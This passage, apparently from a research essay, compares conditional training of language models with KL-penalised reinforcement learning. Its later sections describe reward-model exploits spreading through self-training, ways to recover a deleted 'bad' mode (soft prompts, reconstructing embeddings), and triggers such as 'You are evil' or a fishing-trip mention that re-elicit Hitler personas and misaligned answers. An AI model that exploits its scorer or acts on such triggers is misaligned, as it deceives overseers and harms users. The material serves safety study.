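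For text, this procedure gives exactly the distribution that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty aims for. Suppose a text x has base probability p(x) and reward R. The program draws R with probability P(R) exp(kR)/Z, where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. An ideal conditional model then writes x with probability p(x)/P(R), its share of the texts with that reward. Multiplying the two gives

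p(x) × exp(kR) / Z

P(R) cancels, and the result is the optimum for a KL penalty of strength β = 1/k. The table shows the results of applying the procedure to the four replies, whose rewards are 0.10, 0.50, 0.80 and 0.95.

| k | A | B | C | D | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.445 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.81 |
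| 20 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.94 |

The row for k = 5 matches the earlier results for reinforcement learning with β = 0.2. Each reward belongs to a single reply here, so the reward drawn in the first step determines the reply. If D were two replies with base probabilities of 0.07 and 0.03, both scoring 0.95, the program would still draw 0.95 about 43% of the time. The model would then sample the two replies in a 70 to 30 ratio, so they would appear about 30% and 13% of the time overall. The formula gives the same two figures directly.

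A developer can therefore change k at generation time, whereas reinforcement learning normally needs a new training run for each β. But the labels have to be fine enough. If C and D share a single "good" token, the model writes C twice as often as D whatever the value of k, and the average reward can't exceed 0.85.

The program can also draw a new return before every step, as *Multi-Environment Pretraining Enables Transfer to Action Limited Datasets* (2022) describes. With an ideal model of text, this doesn't change the result. Averaged over the possible draws, each next token gets its usual probability multiplied by the average of exp(kR) over the texts that could follow it, as in the KL-penalised optimum.

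The method depends on accurate predictions of rare returns. Suppose every reply to some prompt scores 0.5, but the model wrongly assigns a probability of 0.01% to a return of 1. With k = 10, the program requests a return of 1 about 1.5% of the time. With k = 20, it does so 69% of the time, and the model still has to extrapolate. The method also needs a probability for each return, which a scalar input like Chua's doesn't supply.

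## Whether the model delivers what is asked, and what this means for safety

Asking for a high score works only if the model has learned what produces high scores and the request changes its output. In experiments with agents, both conditions sometimes fail. This matters for safety because the main arguments that conditional training is safer than reinforcement learning assume that the model's behaviour will score close to what was requested.

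### Luck that looks like skill

When a fixed reward model scores a single reply, chance doesn't affect the score, but the outcome of a conversation also depends on what the other person writes. In *You Can't Count on Luck*, Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) name conversation and driving as tasks in which chance affects the result. Their gambling task resembles the earlier example of a gamble that paid off a tenth of the time, but in their task the safe choice also earns the requested reward.

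The agent picks one of three actions, each equally common in the training data. The table shows two of them. The third is another losing gamble, which never pays exactly 1.

| Action | Share of the data | Chance of earning 1 | Average reward | Share of the episodes that earned 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe choice | 1/3 | 100% | 1 | 2/3 |
| Gamble | 1/3 | 50% | −2.5 | 1/3 |

When a user asks for a reward of 1, an ideal model copies the last column. It gambles a third of the time and earns 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) = −0.17 on average, although the safe choice always earns 1. This happens because the episodes that earned 1 include the gambles that won but not the identical gambles that lost. More data doesn't help, because the proportions stay the same.

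Paster and colleagues prove that a model can reliably deliver an outcome if and only if the environment behaves the same way in the episodes with that outcome as it does in general. The gamble doesn't meet this condition, because it wins half the time overall but every time in the episodes that earned 1. Similarly, a customer-service assistant that guesses at the fault without asking questions will sometimes be right, and the customer may then give it top marks for speed. A model trained on such transcripts and conditioned on top marks would learn to guess.

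Their remedy, ESPER, sorts recorded episodes into groups so that knowing an episode's group doesn't help predict what the environment will do next. It then labels each episode with its group's average return instead of its own, so a gamble is labeled −2.5 whether it won or lost. In a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, where the highest possible score is 1, a decision transformer reached 0.57 at its best target and ESPER reached 0.81. Increasing the decision transformer's data from 5% of the recordings to all 5 million steps made no difference.

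A reward model trained on many people's judgements already does some of this averaging for text, since its score reflects what readers tend to think rather than one reader's opinion. But it doesn't average over the ways a conversation might have gone.

### Scores requested and scores achieved

A model may also give the request too little weight. In *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer*, Tanaka, Abe and colleagues (2024) measured the gap between requested and achieved returns. For each task they chose seven evenly spaced targets, from near the bottom to near the top of the returns in the training data, and rescaled them to run from 0 to 100. The table gives the average error over the seven targets. The ant is a simulated four-legged robot. "Replay" data come from an agent at many stages of learning, and "medium" data come from one mediocre agent.

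| Task | Decision transformer | Return-aligned version |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, replay data | 7.2 | 1.8 |
| Hopper, replay data | 12.2 | 4.4 |
| Ant, replay data | 23.2 | 3.5 |
| HalfCheetah, medium data | 36.9 | 36.3 |
| Breakout | 21.8 | 11.9 |
| Qbert | 184.1 | 40.7 |

An agent that ignored the request and always scored 50 would have an average error of 28.6. The decision transformer's error is lower than that on the replay data and in Breakout, but higher in Qbert and on the medium HalfCheetah data. The medium data probably cover a narrow range of returns, which makes the same miss look larger on this scale.

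On the ant's replay data, the decision transformer's return was far above every target. The remaining target, which is reduced by each reward received, fell below zero, and the agent carried on as before. Tanaka and colleagues trace this to attention weights, which add up to 1 at each position. In the first layer, nearly all of the weight went to the states, leaving little for the remaining target.

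Their version takes the returns out of the main sequence. One added step can attend only to returns, so states can't draw attention away from them. Another uses the current return to rescale and shift each state and action vector just after layer normalisation. The error fell by about 45% on the simulated robots and about 65% on the Atari games.

*Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* tested several decision transformers, including this one, and still found large gaps between requested and achieved returns. Its own method adds a penalty whenever a higher requested return leads to an action with a lower estimated value. The paper also observes that methods which push actions towards the highest estimated value tend to produce high returns whatever the user requests, so improving peak performance can reduce the user's control over the return.

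When a language model processes a long text, its attention is divided between the one reward vector at the start and hundreds of tokens. Castillo and colleagues dealt with this partly by splicing together segments of text in their training data. The preceding text then predicted the next segment less well, which made the labels more useful during training.

### Why some researchers expect conditioning to be safer

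Charlie Steiner, who writes about AI alignment, compares conditioning with reinforcement learning from human feedback. In his account, reinforcement learning produces something like an agent that steers towards the texts it has learned to prefer, while conditional training leaves the model a predictor of what people write when their text gets a certain rating.

He sees two practical benefits in this. Reinforcement learning tends to remove variation that could lower the score, whereas a conditioned model should reproduce the variety of well-rated human text. This helps a user who wants several different suggestions. A user can also request a score that is high but that people regularly achieve, which should produce text that exploits the raters' biases less than the highest-scoring text possible.

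Sam Marks makes a related case for agents trained on recordings of people. These agents learn without acting, so they can't cause damage by experimenting during training. The recordings also reflect values that nobody wrote into the reward. If no one in the recordings knocks over a vase, the agent is unlikely to do so, even if the reward ignores vases. For the same reason, it should be less likely to invent new ways to cheat the scorer, deceive people or resist shutdown. Marks presents these as sketches of arguments that deserve experimental testing, and he acknowledges that such agents can do little better than the best people in the data.

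Both arguments depend on the model following the request. If a user had asked for a modest return as a precaution, the ant that overshot every target would have exceeded it.

### Satisficers, quantilizers and optimisers

Marks separates three ways of asking for a high reward. A user can request one acceptable reward and keep it fixed as the model changes, which resembles a satisficer, an agent that stops at "good enough". A user can also request a percentile of the rewards seen so far, such as the 95th, and update the number as rewards rise. Marks favours this version, which he calls an implementation of a quantilizer, an agent that samples from the top fraction of ordinary behaviour. Finally, the program can draw the requested rewards with exponential weighting, which is equivalent to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Marks is more nervous about this method because he finds it much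 closer to an optimiser.

The differences show up when the reward model makes a mistake. Suppose we add a fifth reply, E, to the four from earlier. E is worthless, but the reward model wrongly scores it at 2.0. The language model writes E once in 1,000 attempts, so it writes A slightly less often.

| Request | Probability of E |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| "Good" token, threshold 0.7 | 0.3% |
| Token for the top tenth | 1% |
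| Target reward 0.95 | 0% |
| Exponential weighting, k = 5 | 45% |
| Target reward 2.0 | 100% |

A token that covers a share q of the data can make any text at most 1/q times more likely. The top-tenth token therefore raises E's probability at most tenfold, however wrong E's score is. The same bound applies to a "good" token, so in a single round of training it acts as a quantilizer.

Threshold and quantile tokens behave differently when the model trains repeatedly on its own output. More and more samples pass a fixed threshold, and once nearly all of them do, the token exerts almost no further selection, so the model behaves like a satisficer. A quantile token's boundary rises as the samples improve, so the token keeps selecting for better ones. If each round replaced the whole pool with samples from the top fifth, three rounds could make a text 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 times as likely as it was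 originally. Lu and colleagues kept their older samples and added a KL penalty, both of which slow this down.

A scalar can implement any of the three. A fixed target of 0.95 resembles a satisficer, although it also excludes replies that score higher. Targets drawn at random from the top tenth of past scores give a quantilizer, and exponentially weighted targets give the optimiser-like version. However, nothing in the scalar input stops a user from requesting 2.0, so the limit depends on whoever sets the target. With tokens, the developer sets the limit during training.

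### What conditioning costs, and what it still exploits

Steiner concedes that conditioning gives the model a much harder problem. The model has to learn the whole range of text at every rating, whereas with reinforcement learning it only has to learn one good way of writing, and he expects harder problems to lead to worse performance. The results for text are better than this suggests. Lu and colleagues used quantile tokens and slightly outperformed PPO, and Hu and colleagues used written scores and roughly matched it. Korbak doubts that conditional pretraining will produce a usable assistant as efficiently as reinforcement learning does, but thinks it could reduce how much reinforcement learning a developer needs.

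A commenter on Steiner's argument questioned whether conditioning preserves variety. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 to imitate highly rated samples, and its output seemed to lose variety just as models' output does after reinforcement learning. Steiner replied that training on ratings of the model's own samples might have amounted to a reinforcement-learning step. The commenter saw no particular reason to believe that and suspected that too much finetuning of any kind was the cause. Steiner had not seen anyone check whether models trained on ratings, such as the chess models, lose variety. Samples from Korbak and colleagues' model were somewhat less varied but had not collapsed. This fits Steiner's view better than the commenter's, though the model was very small.

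Requesting high scores still exploits the reward model's errors, as Steiner acknowledges. Suppose again that quality follows a bell curve and that the reward model's errors have half the spread of quality. In standard deviations of quality, a reply that scores 1 above average has an expected quality 0.8 above average, and the other 0.2 is error. A reply that scores 3 above average has an expected quality 2.4 above average, with 0.6 of error. Under these assumptions, requesting a higher score still produces better text, but the error also grows. Rare, large scoring mistakes, like the one on reply E, are worse because the texts they affect may be the only ones at the very top of the scale.

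Steiner is unsure how useful conditioning will be for systems that act in the world instead of writing text, since variety matters less there.

### When the model trains on its own output

To do better than the people in its data, an agent has to learn from its own attempts, and Marks accepts that this reintroduces new behaviour. After enough rounds, broken vases and deception could look both normal and well rewarded. He hopes this behaviour would spread slowly enough for people to notice it and rate it lower. He also suggests keeping a fixed share of the original human data, such as half, in every round.

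Suppose that one sample in 100,000 exploits the scorer and always scores in the top fifth, and that the model learns each round's data perfectly. If the model trains only on samples requested from the top fifth, exploits become five times as common every round, reaching 0.6% of samples after four rounds and 78% after seven. If half the data are always human, exploits make up only 1.6% of samples after seven rounds but all of them by the twelfth. Their share levels off at a low value only if more than 80% of the data stay human. Keeping half the data human therefore only delays the exploit's spread, and someone still has to find the exploit and correct its score.

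Marks himself lists further weaknesses. A harmful strategy may differ from a good one in only a few actions, in which case it could appear suddenly. A model may also behave unpredictably in situations unlike its training data. He proposes checking whether agents trained this way find a known trick for scoring unlimited points in Qbert, and whether they adopt it gradually or all at once.

### Behaviour kept behind the "bad" token

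In the online discussion of their paper, Korbak and colleagues said that their models tended to write toxic text when prompted with the "bad" token, but not always, since the token covered about 95% of sentences. When "bad" covers 95% of the data, the text it labels can be on average at most about 1.05 (1/0.95) times as toxic as the data as a whole, so an ideal model given the "bad" token is hardly more toxic than a model with ordinary training. The danger is greater with quantile tokens, because the worst fifth of the data can be up to five times as toxic as the average.

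One commenter proposed deleting the "bad" token just before release, as Lu and colleagues had suggested for the tokens marking their most toxic levels, so that anyone who wanted the bad behaviour would have to rediscover the token's embedding. In a forum reply, Korbak agreed and added that a developer could also block the embedding's direction inside the model, by subtracting from each internal vector the part that points in that direction.

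Even after the "bad" token is deleted, there are two ways to get "bad" text. First, a user can leave out the "good" token. Korbak and colleagues left the control token off 1% of sentences, so their model also learned to write without one. Without "good", it should produce ordinary internet text, which under their threshold was almost the same as "bad" text. The developer therefore has to make sure that every prompt includes "good". Second, anyone who has the weights can search for an input vector that makes the model produce toxic text again. Castillo and colleagues attacked their own model with such optimised vectors, called soft prompts.

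Blocking a direction to reduce toxicity works best if that direction represents little else. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) found that pretraining language models on more toxic text made their representations of toxicity overlap less with other features. These models wrote more toxic text at first, but later training reduced it more easily. Too much toxic data seemed to reverse this benefit. The results give some support to keeping bad text in the data and removing the behaviour afterwards.

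Participants also discussed a more drastic idea, spoiling the "bad" sentences in the training data so that the bad mode would be of little use. Two of them guessed that this would harm the "good" mode too. The team had not systematically compared what the model could do in each mode.

### Removing the low end of a scalar

With the linear function e(r) = w r + b, deleting w or b would also destroy the vectors for good text. Blocking the direction w wouldn't help either, because the vectors for different rewards differ only along w. Every request would then give the same vector, and the user would lose all control over quality.

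A company that runs the model on its own servers can reject targets below 0.8. If it publishes the weights, anyone can remove that check. The company could instead compute one vector, such as e(0.95), store it as an ordinary control token and delete w and b. This gives the same protection as deleting the "bad" token, but the model no longer accepts a numeric target.

Storing two vectors already gives the line away. Suppose the developer keeps only e(0.8) and e(1). Then

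5 e(0.8) − 4 e(1) = 5 (0.8w + b) − 4 (w + b) = b = e(0)

and a user can calculate the vector for the worst text from the two for good text. Two control tokens for the best levels don't reveal the worst level's embedding in this way.

Gorishniy and colleagues' piecewise linear encoding offers a compromise. The developer keeps only the vector at the lower edge of the top bin and the vector that leads from there to the upper edge. Users can still request any score within the top bin. Extending that line downwards misses the vectors for low scores, because the original path bends at the edge of the bin. An attacker could still search for those vectors, as with a deleted token.

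### Whether bad behaviour leaks into ordinary use

Behaviour learned under a bad label might also appear without the label. The best evidence comes from inoculation prompting, in which a developer puts an instruction to behave badly before bad training examples and omits it after training. The instruction serves as a "bad" label written in words.

Labelling an unwanted behaviour in the training prompts can prevent much of it from appearing by default. Wichers and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, rewarded replies in training for being both playful and brief. When the training prompts asked for brevity, the model became almost as playful as after ordinary training but hardly any briefer. Tan and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, found that models trained this way on insecure code rarely misbehaved by default, but the prompt "You are evil"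 easily brought the bad behaviour back.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) ran a stronger test in *Conditional misalignment*, varying the prompt after training. In one experiment, they finetuned GPT-4.1 on 90 personal questions with answers that matched Hitler's biography, mixed with about 3,000 harmless examples. The system prompt during training was "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". They trained ten models this way and excluded one in which the Hitler persona still appeared without the prompt. All the tests used an unusual answer format from the 90 questions. This format triggers the persona in models trained without the prompt.

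| Training | Prompt at test time | Model says it is Hitler | Misaligned answers to other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the prompt | none | 31% | 11% |
| With the prompt | none | almost never | 6% |
| With the prompt | the training prompt | nearly 100% | 13% |

The label greatly reduced leakage into unlabelled use, but made the behaviour stronger when the label was used again. Other prompts could also trigger it. With "When roleplaying, be funny!", the rate at which models claimed to be Hitler ranged from 0% to 90%, depending on the model. Even instructions never to adopt an unexpected character triggered the persona to some extent. A second set of models, trained with a differently worded prompt, showed the persona only under prompts very close to that one, so the amount of leakage depends heavily on the label.

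Training on the model's own samples reduced the problem. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions, with a prompt that asked for them. When GPT-4.1 had written the answers itself, harmless and opposite prompts no longer triggered misaligned replies to other questions. The exact training prompt still did so 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% when another model had written the answers. This is mildly encouraging for methods that label the model's own samples, such as the one from Lu and colleagues.

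A model can also learn to use a feature of its training data as a label, even if nobody intended it as one. When a fifth of GPT-4o's finetuning data were poisonous fish recipes and the rest were safe recipes without fish, the model gave no misaligned answers to a standard set of general questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip. Tests that use only neutral prompts would miss this problem. An explicit "good" label would have to compete with cues like the mention of fishing, as it did with the list of email addresses that led a model to output personal information.

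*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that a prompt brought the behaviour back more strongly when it put the model into an internal state closer to the one produced by the training prompt. If the same holds for other labels, a new control token has an advantage, because training can move its embedding away from those of ordinary words and other levels. A scalar input places the vectors for 0.3 and 0.4 close together by design, so bad behaviour learned at 0.3 may also appear at 0.4. These experiments used sentences as labels, so the effect of a token or a number remains to be tested.
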